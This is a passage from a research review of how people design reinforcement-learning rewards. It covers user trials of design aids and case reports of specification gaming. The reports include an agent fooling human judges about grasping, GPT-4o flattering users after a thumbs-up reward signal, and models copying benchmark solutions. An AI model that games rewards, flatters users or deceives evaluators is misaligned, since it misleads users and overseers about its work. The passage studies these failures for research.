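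Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave 11 practitioners a task closer to real design work. All had a master's degree or a doctorate and used reinforcement learning in their work. They tuned a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a small spacecraft has to land between two flags. The reward was a weighted sum of eight features: changes in distance to the pad, speed, tilt and number of legs on the ground; use of the side engines; use of the main engine; crashing; and landing safely.

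One of the paper's authors acted as the domain expert and chose the better clip in each of 148 pairs. Participants watched 15 of these pairs, read descriptions and pseudocode for the features, and then adjusted the weights until they were satisfied. After each change, they saw the return that their reward gave each clip. The researchers randomly assigned five people to a control group, which saw only these returns, and six to a group that also saw the coefficient. Nobody trained an agent during the session.

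The control group therefore had information beyond the reward itself. Its members could check whether their weights favoured the expert's choice in each pair, and lacked only the summary number.

The researchers trained agents with each participant's final reward and counted how often the lander touched down on the pad in 125 test flights. The average success rate was 0.20 in the control group and 0.63 in the group with the coefficient. The paper reports a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two groups, with U = 24.5 and p = 0.042. The p-value is one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. If one more control participant had written a reward as good as the best in that group, the one-sided p-value would have risen to about 0.13. Participants who saw the coefficient also reported a workload about 30% lower.

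| Participant | Coefficient of final reward | Landed on the pad | Adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control P1 | 0.68 | 0% | 8 |
| Control P2 | 0.61 | 0% | 21 |
| Control P3 | 0.24 | 0% | 79 |
| Control P4 | 0.41 | 0% | 54 |
| Control P5 | 0.64 | 99% | 86 |
| Aided P1 | 0.75 | 60% | 19 |
| Aided P2 | 0.62 | 100% | 5 |
| Aided P3 | 0.42 | 0% | 16 |
| Aided P4 | 0.73 | 17% | 55 |
| Aided P5 | 0.76 | 100% | 80 |
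| Aided P6 | 0.81 | 99% | 89 |

On average, the control group made about 50 adjustments and the aided group about 44, so the coefficient saved little work. Four of the five control participants ended with a reward that never got the lander to the pad.

Some of the mistakes were basic. The distance feature measures the change in distance to the pad, so a negative weight rewards approaching the pad. Control P4 and aided P3 gave the feature a positive weight, which rewards flying away. After 79 adjustments, control P3 had a reward of 20 for crashing and 5 for every step on which a side engine fired, so 20 steps of firing earned as much as the 100 for a safe landing. The sign convention may have confused people, and such mistakes are easy to make when the screen doesn't show what the lander would do.

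Other bad rewards looked sensible. The final rewards of control P1 and aided P2 were nearly the same:

| Feature | Control P1 | Aided P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | −1 | −1 |
| Speed | 0 | 0.1 |
| Tilt | −1 | −0.1 |
| Leg contact | 1 | 1 |
| Side engines | −0.1 | 0 |
| Main engine | −0.1 | 0 |
| Crash | −10 | −10 |
| Safe landing | 10 | 10 |
| **Landed on the pad** | **0%** | **100%** |

The engine penalties are a likely reason for the difference. With both engines on, control P1's lander loses 0.2 per step, so 100 steps of firing cancel the 20-point difference between landing and crashing. Discounting makes this worse, because at the training discount factor of 0.99, a landing bonus 200 steps away is worth only 1.3 at the start. This is probably the reverse of the driving audit's problem, with a small penalty accumulating until it outweighs the landing bonus.

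The coefficient would not have revealed this problem, since it was higher for the reward whose agents never reached the pad (0.68) than for the one whose agents always did (0.62). Across all 11 participants, it was only a rough guide to whether agents would land on the pad. The three rewards that scored below 0.6 all failed completely, and the four above 0.7 all produced some landings on the pad. Of the four in between, two failed and two succeeded almost every time. Lunar Lander's default reward has a coefficient of 0.62, and agents trained with it landed on the pad every time.

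P4, who had the aid, made 55 adjustments and ended with every weight at zero except a reward of 1,000 for landing safely. That reward function agrees fairly well with the expert's preferences, but it gives a new agent almost nothing to learn from, and the lander reached the pad on 17% of flights.

The two groups may also have differed from the start. On a seven-point scale, the aided group rated its experience in reward design at 5.8 on average and the control group at 5.0. Muslimani and colleagues found no significant difference, but with groups of only five and six people, the test could easily have missed one.

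Even so, the two trials add to Booth and colleagues' finding that experts write bad rewards. Those experts could have been hasty or chosen poorly among the rewards they tried. The practitioners in the trials had a finished reward in front of them, or the return it gave to each clip, and most still couldn't tell what it would produce. More explanation of how rewards add up might have helped some of them, but general advice would not easily have helped them tell apart the two rewards in the last table.

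### One environment at a time

Many of the rewards from the Hungry Thirsty sessions worked in one layout and failed in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) tested whether people find it easier to design for one environment at a time. Participants either looked for a single reward that worked in every training environment, or wrote a separate reward for each and let a program combine them. The program uses a form of inverse reward design, treating each reward as evidence about one underlying goal.

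The participants were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so the results concern people in general rather than practitioners. Thirty of them set weights for different kinds of terrain in five gridworlds. Sixty others set four weights for a robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. In both tasks, participants saw the path that a hidden true reward produced and moved sliders until their own reward produced the same path.

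Averaged over the two tasks, people who wrote separate rewards took 51% less time. The resulting behaviour also had 70% less regret (true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour) in new environments. In the gridworld, the average rating for speed and ease of use rose from 2.35 to 5.49. All these differences were statistically significant in both tasks, though only barely for time in the gridworld (p = 0.04).

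In the gridworld study, every participant wrote the separate rewards before the single one. Practice should have made the single reward easier to write, but tiredness could have made it harder. The robot-arm study is better evidence because it varied the order and found the same pattern.

The lower regret with separate rewards is partly due to the program's inference. When the researchers applied the same kind of inference to the single reward, its regret fell but remained significantly higher than with separate rewards. Time and ease of use depend more directly on the designer.

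Three follow-up studies with 80 people each found smaller gains, averaging 26% less time and 44% less regret. Separate rewards helped most when each gridworld contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. They made little difference when each contained only two, which makes the trade-offs trivial, or all five, so that every environment involves the whole problem. The time saving was clear with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. People spent longer on an environment when fewer rewards would produce the desired path, so the work seems to get harder as a person has to satisfy more trade-offs at once.

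These participants had an easier job than a real designer. They didn't have to decide what good behaviour was, and they could see the new path each time they moved a slider. They could find a good reward by trial and error, without predicting the path it would produce. Ratner and colleagues acknowledge that showing people the desired path is a limitation.

A designer also has to choose which environments to test. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) studied this choice with 14 robotics experts from their institution. The experts set the weights of six reward features for a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones. They had ten minutes to learn the features, then designed rewards over four rounds, with a new environment each time.

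Each expert did this with three ways of choosing the next environment. In the first, a program kept a range of guesses about the expert's true reward and picked the environment where the expert's answer would narrow that range most. The second picked the environments where cars and cones were closest to the expert's car, on the theory that these are the hardest. The third picked at random.

He and Dragan counted how often the car broke any of seven rules, such as those against colliding, leaving the road and stopping. The program's choices led to the fewest violations in new environments. The paper shows this result in a figure but gives no effect size or significance test for it, and the p-value below 0.05 that it reports comes from simulated designers. The study also had no group that worked entirely in the usual way, since even the random method supplied the environments.

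The experts' ratings of the car's behaviour are more informative about people. The experts rated it worse in the environments the program chose than in the crowded ones, which tended to be repetitive and posed difficulties the experts had probably dealt with in earlier rounds. In the simulations, a crash could happen on a road with only two other cars, so how difficult a scene looks is a poor guide to where a reward will fail.

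Some of the environments with the worst ratings broke none of the seven rules, and in several the car narrowly avoided a collision. When the experts saw the driving their own rewards had produced, they recognised that it was bad. This fits the Lunar Lander results, where participants saw numbers but never watched a lander trained on their reward.

### What it costs to know what the expert wants

Both trials of the coefficient began with preferences that someone else had already supplied. Muslimani and colleagues acknowledge that the time comparison in their 2025 study leaves out the time spent ranking. The expert in the Lunar Lander study judged 148 pairs, which would take more than an hour at half a minute each.

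Once the preferences have been collected, a program can also fit the weights to them directly. Muslimani and colleagues did this with the same 148 preferences and the same eight features. With the resulting rewards, the lander reached the pad 70% of the time, compared with 63% for practitioners who used the coefficient, a difference that was not significant. A designer who already has the preferences may therefore gain little by tuning the weights by hand.

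The domain expert in this trial was an author, who knew the study's purpose and had reason to label the clips carefully. An outside expert might be less consistent, or might disagree with colleagues about what counts as a good landing. The success rate doesn't depend on the expert's labels, so the author could not have inflated it directly. But the trial gives little evidence of how the coefficient would perform with preferences from someone busy or undecided.

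The features were also fixed in all four studies, so participants chose weights or chose between finished rewards but never had to decide what to measure. The audit examined ten driving rewards closely, and all of them left out something that matters, which no choice of weights can correct. If no weights bring the coefficient close to 1, that might alert a designer to a missing feature. The best fitted weights for Lunar Lander reached 0.88, and the remaining disagreement could come from a missing feature, inconsistent labels, or a search that stopped too early.

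## Exploits that designers did not foresee: case reports and checks of released rewards

In the trials of design aids, someone else had already decided what the reward should measure. Designers who decide this for themselves sometimes discover only after training that they chose badly, and they have reported the resulting exploits since the 1990s. A few audits from 2026 also examined a known number of policies or tests, so we can calculate how often they found faults.

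### A bicycle and a boat

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward during the half of each lap when it headed roughly towards the goal and lost none during the other half. Randløv and Alstrøm seem to have assumed that an agent rewarded for approaching the goal would eventually reach it.

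A 2016 university lecture on the shaping paper by Ng and colleagues reduces the bicycle problem to four squares in a row, with the goal beyond the last one. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To encourage the bicycle toward the goal, the designer adds 3 to each move to the right. A step right now gives 2 and a step left still gives −1, so going forward and back gives 1. Without discounting, each extra round trip before going to the goal raises the total, so the best policy never finishes.

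Giving the four squares potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 fixes this. A step right still earns 2, but a step left now loses 4. A round trip therefore loses 2, as it would without the hint.

Randløv and Alstrøm caught their mistake early, and their paper reports an agent that does reach the goal. The mistake is known only because they chose to describe it after fixing it.

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course but get no direct credit for progress around it. Clark and Amodei had assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark.

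The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored about 20% more than human players on average, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally.

The agent outscored the humans, but the score was both the reward and the measure of success, so someone had to watch the boat to see the problem.

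The preference-ordering check that Knox and colleagues applied to driving papers would have exposed the flaw in this reward, because circling in the lagoon has a higher return than finishing the race. But a designer can make that comparison only after thinking of the circling behavior. The check worked so well for driving partly because a car crash is an obvious bad trajectory to test.

The boat and bicycle cases also differ in who wrote the reward. The makers of CoastRunners presumably designed its score for people who already wanted to win the race, and OpenAI reused it to train an agent that had no separate incentive to win. Booth and colleagues' survey suggests that such reuse is common.

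### A catalogue of about 60 cases

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around 60 examples from existing lists and other researchers' contributions. It defines specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.

In one example, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face, which the designers assumed would be high only if the block was on top of the blue one. The arm instead flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face without stacking the block. Krakovna and colleagues explain that to close this loophole, the reward would also have to require that the red block's top face be above its bottom face and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. People take both conditions for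 granted when they picture a stacked block.

In a second example, people watched a simulated hand through a camera and judged whether it was grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. The designers had replaced a written reward with human judgement and assumed that the judges could see what was happening. In a third example, a designer wanted a simulated robot to walk, but the robot hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, because the simulated physics allowed a movement nobody had anticipated.

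Krakovna and colleagues write that such assumptions are more often "details that simply never occurred to the designer" than assumptions the designer stated. They expect researchers to make more of these mistakes as tasks grow too complex for anyone to consider every detail. They also note that a stronger learner may find a loophole that a weaker one misses.

They also describe the boat's points as a shaping reward, but according to OpenAI the points were the game's own score. The difference matters when the case is used as evidence about designers, because by OpenAI's account the mistake was trusting a score made for another purpose, not writing a bad shaping reward.

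The catalogue shows that exploits occur in many kinds of task and surprise competent people, but not how often they occur. Krakovna and colleagues call the behaviours common, but nobody recorded how many reward functions worked as intended over the same period. Sixty failures would be alarming among 600 reward functions but not among 60,000.

The reported cases could make exploits seem more or less common than they are. People are more likely to send in funny or striking cases than dull ones. But designers fix many exploits without telling anyone, which may be why the published driving rewards contained no blatant loopholes. Other exploits probably go unnoticed.

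Booth and colleagues' survey gives a better idea of how common loopholes are. Of the respondents, 29% had closed one, but with so few answers the true share among similar practitioners could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 50%.

Counting exploits also requires someone to decide what the designer would have wanted. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, once astonished expert players with a move that proved pivotal in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. People admired the move, though it was as unexpected as the flipped block. Krakovna and colleagues place the two on a single spectrum and say that they have no objective way to separate good surprises from bad ones.

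### A reward signal based on thumbs-up

Developers of language models have published more recent accounts of their own mistakes. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong.

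OpenAI trains these models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes the highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Much of the reward design is therefore choosing and weighting these signals.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the combined changes in the update weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

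For example, suppose the primary signal rates an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback rates them 0.5 and 0.9. If the total is a weighted average, the honest answer scores higher when user feedback has less than a third of the weight, and the flattering answer scores higher above that. A small change in the weights can therefore reverse which answer training favours, even if neither signal changes. Participant P23's gridworld reward was just as sensitive to a single number.

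OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the post reports no experiment that retrained the model without the new signal. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement from earlier the same week, attributed the problem more simply to too much attention to short-term feedback.

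The company had tested the update in several ways before launch.

| Test | Result | Why it did not stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations on fixed sets of questions | Generally good | None of the tests required for launch tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model | Users seemed to like it | The measures lacked the detail to reveal the problem |
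| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some said that the model "felt" slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the other two tests |

Another weakness of the A/B test was that its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward signal came from. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings will flatter them and then do well in a test that counts such ratings. The expert testers used a different standard, and only they noticed anything before launch.

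OpenAI had partly foreseen this problem. It says it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. However, it had no sycophancy test that could block a launch. It has since added sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence, even when the metrics look good.

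### A reward signal that favoured goblins

About a year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures, which began with GPT-5.1, to a reward signal. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after that model launched.

The source was the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that one reward signal scored responses that mentioned these creatures higher than otherwise similar responses that didn't. The designers presumably wanted playful language and did not consider which words the signal would favour.

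The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions. On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. The habit also spread beyond that personality, because later training can reinforce a rewarded quirk in other contexts, especially when developers reuse the model's outputs as training data.

Checking which of two nearly identical answers scores higher is essentially the loophole test that Knox and colleagues recommend. It worked well here, but again only after people had noticed the goblins and knew what to vary. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. OpenAI had removed the signal and filtered creature words out of the training data, but employees who tested the new model immediately saw the same habit.

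Both accounts come from the company that made the mistake, and only it has access to the rewards. Its explanations help show how such errors arise, but outsiders cannot check them, and other mistakes may never have led to a public post.

### Language models as reward writers

If people overlook so much, a program that writes and tests many rewards might do better. Eureka (Ma and colleagues, 2023) was an early system of this kind. Its language model writes rewards from a task description and the environment's source code, and receives statistics from each round of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* says rewards from Eureka and a similar system typically far surpass human-written ones.

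That superiority is measured by the task score, which Eureka also uses to choose which reward to keep. Some of Eureka's advantage probably comes from the number of attempts. In the 2026 paper's experiments, a typical search trained 40 agents, about ten times as many rewards as Booth and colleagues' participants tried. A benchmark's human-written rewards may also suit a different learner from the one used in the comparison.

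The 2026 paper also introduced a benchmark, BIRD, which puts 14 published methods into a common framework so that researchers can compare them fairly. Six ran on 21 simulated robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, writing every reward. REvolve did best overall, and the other five performed about equally well.

The four design choices that clearly helped, out of the 30 tested, were simple:

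- keep the version of the agent from the moment in training when its return was highest
- give the language model a summary of the results
- choose between rewards by the agent's success at the task
- show the language model the last four turns of the conversation

Some of the other 26 may help a little, because nine tasks are too few to detect small effects. Even so, several choices that the researchers expected to work did not, so their intuitions about how to revise a reward were not much more reliable than those of people who write rewards by hand.

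Combining a few simple choices worked better. Two new methods built this way ranked first and second across all 21 tasks, although the researchers had tuned one on only four tasks and the other not at all.

During that work they also checked about 600 generated rewards before training, testing whether an expert policy earned more from each reward than a random policy did. All of them passed. This is a good result for the language model, but the test is easy. The boat's score would very likely have passed too, since a player who races well hits far more targets than one who steers at random. An exploit is a problem because it earns more than the expert does, and comparing only an expert and a random policy cannot reveal that.

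Repeated revision didn't make the generated rewards more like the human-written ones either. The paper measured this with the EPIC distance, which ignores potential-based shaping. It is 0 when two rewards favour the same best policies and about 0.7 when they are unrelated. On ten robot-arm tasks, the generated rewards were 0.2 to 0.3 from the human-written ones, so the language model had interpreted the tasks fairly well from the start. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in only one of 40 method-task combinations, and rose in ten. A reward's distance from the human-written one also barely predicted how well an agent trained with it would perform.

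The search found rewards that train better agents but differ from the reward a person had written. This fits earlier experiments by Singh, Sorg and their colleagues, in which the best reward for a limited learner often differed from its designer's goal. It also means that only the benchmark score keeps the search's result close to what people want.

### High scores without walking

To check whether the benchmark scores deserve that trust, two of the paper's authors rated 257 video clips of trained agents. They judged completion (whether the agent had achieved the task) and, for most clips, naturalness (whether it had done so in the way they expected). The table compares the completion ratings with the benchmark's scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the raters and the benchmark ranked the clips in the same order and 0 if the two orders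 are unrelated.

| Set of tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (a robot arm handles objects) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (a robot helps a patient) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (a humanoid walks or crawls) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

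The two weak correlations have different causes. In Assistax, the raters were more lenient than the benchmark because they often couldn't see from the camera angle whether the tool was touching the patient. In HumanoidBench, the benchmark was more lenient because an agent can satisfy its walking reward without doing what most people would call walking. That reward multiplies terms for upright posture, forward speed close to one metre per second and gentle use of the motors.

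Nine of the 67 HumanoidBench policies earned more than 75% of that hand-written reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Because reinforcement learning often finds odd movements, the researchers checked whether the learner was at fault by programming two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much as the trained ones. One possible reason is that the reward depends on speed at each moment, so every forward swing earns something even if the robot goes nowhere.

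The nine out of 67 is not a rate of exploitation, because the researchers chose clips to cover a range of scores, and the share of high scorers depends partly on that choice. Nearly every humanoid also looked unnatural, whatever its score, with 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings at the bottom of the scale. The two hand-programmed policies are stronger evidence. They prove that a policy can collect most of the reward without walking or crawling normally, and this doesn't depend on how many policies the raters saw.

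The ratings also have limits. There were only two raters, and although they didn't know which method had produced each clip, they were authors and knew the study's purpose. On the 17 clips that both rated for naturalness, their ratings had a correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.83 for completion. Naturalness is also a demanding standard, because someone who only wants a robot to cross a room may not mind if it hops. Across all the tasks, 11 of the 75 clips with high completion ratings (15%) had very low naturalness ratings.

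A rater who watches a video of an agent can miss an exploit because force is not visible. In the Assistax benchmark, an agent that had to scratch a simulated patient's itch scored well on the hand-written reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons. That is about the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. A separate measure in the benchmark, designed to reflect human preferences, gave this agent a poor score.

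Replacing human raters with an AI model would not solve this. Claude Opus 5 also rated the clips, and on low-scoring agents it was about as close to the benchmark as the human raters. On high-scoring agents, its average error almost doubled to about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.23 for the humans. Methods that rely on such a judge therefore get their least reliable feedback on high-scoring agents, which are also the most likely to have found an exploit.

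### Tests that reject correct programs

OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, covered far more material. Both benchmarks give a model problems from real software projects and run tests on the code it writes. The tests are used for grading rather than training, so an error in them distorts a published score but does not necessarily affect what any model learned. But they are written definitions of success, much like a sparse reward, and people can check them one at a time.

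OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended that developers move to SWE-bench Pro. According to Useful Machines, a blog that summarises the post, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected working code. Flaws are most likely in hard problems like these, so the percentage overstates the rate for the whole benchmark. But if the audit is right, at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems (16%) are flawed, even though human reviewers had approved all of them.

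Later in the year, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are also broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* attributes this to requirements that are too strict, too vague or misleading, because the tasks come from real projects and were not written as exam questions. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable cases at 15% to 24%. Some of the benchmark's tests accept only the exact class names that the original programmers used. The two estimates probably differ because the auditors used different criteria, but both are high for a benchmark that OpenAI had recommended months earlier.

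Most exploits, like the boat's, earn credit for something the designers didn't want, but these tests fail to credit something their designers did want. The causes are similar. Someone who already knows the intended solution writes a check that fits it and doesn't think of what else could pass or fail.

If a developer used such a test as a reward, a model would get nothing for writing a correct program and full marks for guessing or remembering the expected names. A similar problem has already affected the benchmark scores. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

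### Could designers have predicted these exploits?

All of these accounts describe exploits that people discovered after overlooking them, so they are weak evidence of how well designers foresee exploits. An exploit seems obvious once someone has described it, and designers who predict one close the loophole and have nothing to report. A direct test would ask designers to list, before training, the exploits they expect from a given reward, and would then compare the lists with what the agents did. A search found no such study.

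The closest thing to a direct test is the trial in which practitioners without aids often failed to pick the better of two rewards. However, they only had to predict which reward would work better, not how the worse one would fail. The GPT-4o case suggests that experts can sometimes identify the right risk in general terms and still release a system that has it.

*SimHack* (2026) makes predictions before training with a program instead of a designer. It uses data from earlier training runs to predict t₅₀, the first training step at which at least half of a model's sampled attempts exploit the reward. Measuring t₅₀ requires already being able to recognise the exploit, so the method can forecast when a known kind of exploit will become this common but cannot reveal one that nobody has thought of.

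*SimHack* finds that how often a model exploits the reward before training is not enough to predict how early the exploit will take over, because several other parts of the training set-up also affect the outcome. A designer who reads only the reward function has even less information for making this prediction.

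## What the findings imply for models of the designer

More than half of the participants in Booth and colleagues' study submitted a reward that failed in some layout. An agent that maximises written rewards literally will therefore sometimes learn to do the wrong thing very well. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, but it appeared six years before Booth and colleagues' study, so its model of the designer could not draw on their observations.

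### How inverse reward design works

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The maps she has in mind contain only dirt, grass and targets. The robot then meets lava, to which her reward gives an arbitrary value, and it may drive in. A reward that heavily penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on Alice's maps, so her reward is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava. A robot that knows which maps she had in mind can work this out.

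The designer model behind this reasoning makes a written reward more probable the better its behaviour serves the true goal in the designer's test environment M:

P(written | true, M) = exp(β × V(written, true, M)) / Z(true, M)

V is the expected true return (the return measured by the designer's real goal) of an agent that pursues the written reward in M. β sets how good the designer is at choosing rewards. At β = 0, every reward is equally probable whatever the goal. As β grows, the designer becomes almost certain to write one of the rewards that work best in M. The size of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the true returns, because doubling all of them has the same effect as doubling β.

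Z is the sum of exp(β × V) over every reward the designer could have written, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z is large if the goal is easy to achieve, because many candidate rewards would then serve it. So a written reward counts as evidence for a goal only if it serves that goal better than the alternatives would have.

Bayes' rule then turns the model around:

P(true | written, M) ∝ P(written | true, M) × P(true)

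P(true), the prior, is the probability of each goal before anyone sees the written reward. The result is the posterior, the probability afterwards.

Z is the hard part to compute because each candidate reward in the sum requires solving a separate planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums over a random sample of candidates. The other replaces the sum over rewards with a sum over trajectories, which is equivalent to assuming that Alice gave β demonstrations of the behaviour her reward produces in M.

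Inverse Reward Design reports tests on small maps, where a robot that sampled possible goals from the posterior and planned for the worst of them entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. Such a robot also avoids unfamiliar things that would have been good, like a pot of gold. No study participants designed rewards. The researchers drew the written reward at random in the simpler tests and chose it themselves in the harder ones. They left studies with people, and models of designers who make systematic errors, to future work.

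### The assumptions and the evidence

The formula assumes that designers choose rewards by the behaviour that results. Trial and error, which nearly all the surveyed practitioners used, is good evidence for this. Designers who work that way don't need to predict the behaviour, as long as they look at it. But they can only choose among the rewards they try, and Booth and colleagues' participants tried about four each, most of them written by rating situations one at a time. The final reward is probably still close to a first draft, and the formula doesn't model how people write first drafts.

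Computing V also requires knowing how the agent will behave under each reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists this among the things the method takes as known, along with the written reward and the set of candidates. In practice researchers have used a planner that is close to perfect. Real learners are not, and the overfitting experiments showed how much a reward's success can depend on the learner's settings. For example, the best policy for the reward [−0.05, 0.2, 1, 1] from the trial of design aids eats, even in the hard layout, but trained agents hardly ever ate. A designer who tried it would have seen a hungry agent and rejected the reward, but a program that assumes a perfect planner would rate it as good for that designer's goal.

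Ratner and colleagues contrast their approach with that of Singh and colleagues, who model an ideal designer and an agent with limits. Their own model puts the limits on the designer. Later evidence suggests that designers and agents usually both have limits.

The test environment has to be known too. For published rewards it often isn't, as Knox and colleagues found with the driving papers.

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) raises the harder problem that the designer may be wrong about the environment. In its example, one switch takes an agent to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and the supervisor has mixed up the switches. Any reward the supervisor would accept sends the agent to the unsafe state. The paper concludes that a single true reward need not exist, and that this rules out inverse reward design.

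That conclusion is too strong for this example. In their formalism, a reward depends on a state and an action, and the agent cannot act once it reaches an end state, so the supervisor can reward only switch presses. A reward for arriving in the safe state would work however the switches were wired. Their general point still holds, because a designer with false beliefs can write a reward that works only in the environment they imagine. Inverse reward design could handle this if M were the imagined environment, but someone would then have to find out what the designer imagined.

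Shaping is less of a problem for the method than one might expect. The formula requires only that the written reward produce behaviour that serves the goal in M, so the reward need not resemble the goal. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so with a perfect planner it also leaves the posterior unchanged. An ad hoc hint doesn't harm the inference either, provided it doesn't worsen behaviour in M. Suppose a driving reward penalises distance from the lane centre, and the designer tested it only on roads where swerving was never necessary. The posterior then rightly leaves open whether the designer cares about the lane centre for its own sake or only wants a safe car.

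The hint causes trouble when it changes the best policy in M itself and the designer doesn't notice. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a small hint can do this. In its example, an agent waits a long time, passes through a halfway state with a reward of −1, collects a prize and starts again. If the prize is worth 100 and the average wait is 50 steps, going for the prize earns about 2 per step. If the written reward gives the halfway state 5, a twentieth of the prize, an agent can earn 5 per step by staying there, while its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

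Marklund and colleagues trace the problem to environments where the valuable state is hard to revisit but a state that is useful only as a step towards it is easy to revisit. Hungry Thirsty is similar when food and water are in opposite corners, because the agent can stay at the water and avoid thirst almost indefinitely but must walk a long way for each meal. Inverse reward design infers from this mistake that the designer wanted the agent to stay halfway.

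Z also depends on an assumption about what else the designer could have written. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats many kinds of human feedback, including written rewards, as a choice from a set of options, with the probability normalised over that set. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that when the assumed set is wrong, some errors distort the inferred reward while others make no difference on average. Researchers assume very large sets for written rewards. Ratner and colleagues, for example, sampled weights from a whole cube, but a person who tries four rewards has compared very few of the options in a set that size.

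Finally, the method as first proposed uses only the designer's final reward. It ignores the rewards that real designers try and reject along the way, each of which produced an agent they found unsatisfactory.

### Rewards that work in one layout

Booth and colleagues see their results as support for inverse reward design, which was built for rewards that are right in the environments the designer considered but wrong elsewhere. Many of the submitted rewards were valid only with food and water in adjacent corners. If the designer tested only this easy layout, the posterior should remain uncertain for the hard one.

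However, five of the 30 rewards failed even in the easy layout, and the formula can treat those only as random slips. About eleven others worked in the easy layout but failed in the hard one, possibly because the participants who wrote them never saw that layout. If every participant trained four agents, each in a random layout, about six of the 30 would never have seen the hard layout, which is too few to explain all eleven failures. But participants may have trained an agent on their final reward only once, and a single run had a two-in-three chance of missing the hard layout. If so, unseen layouts could explain all eleven.

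The paper does not report which layouts each participant's agents trained in, so readers cannot distinguish participants who never saw the failure from those who saw it and took it for slow learning. The method works well for the first group, but its inferences about the second would be wrong because it assumes that a designer who has seen bad behaviour is unlikely to keep the reward.

### P23's reward as evidence

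Participant P23's reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], shows how much depends on this. The following numbers are a rough calculation made for this comparison and come from none of the papers. Suppose the designer could have had only two goals, keeping the agent from being hungry or keeping it from being thirsty, and that both were equally likely beforehand. The true score is the share of steps on which the goal is met. A perfect planner either stays at the water or goes back and forth between water and food. With the same simplifications as in the earlier calculation for P23, the scores are:

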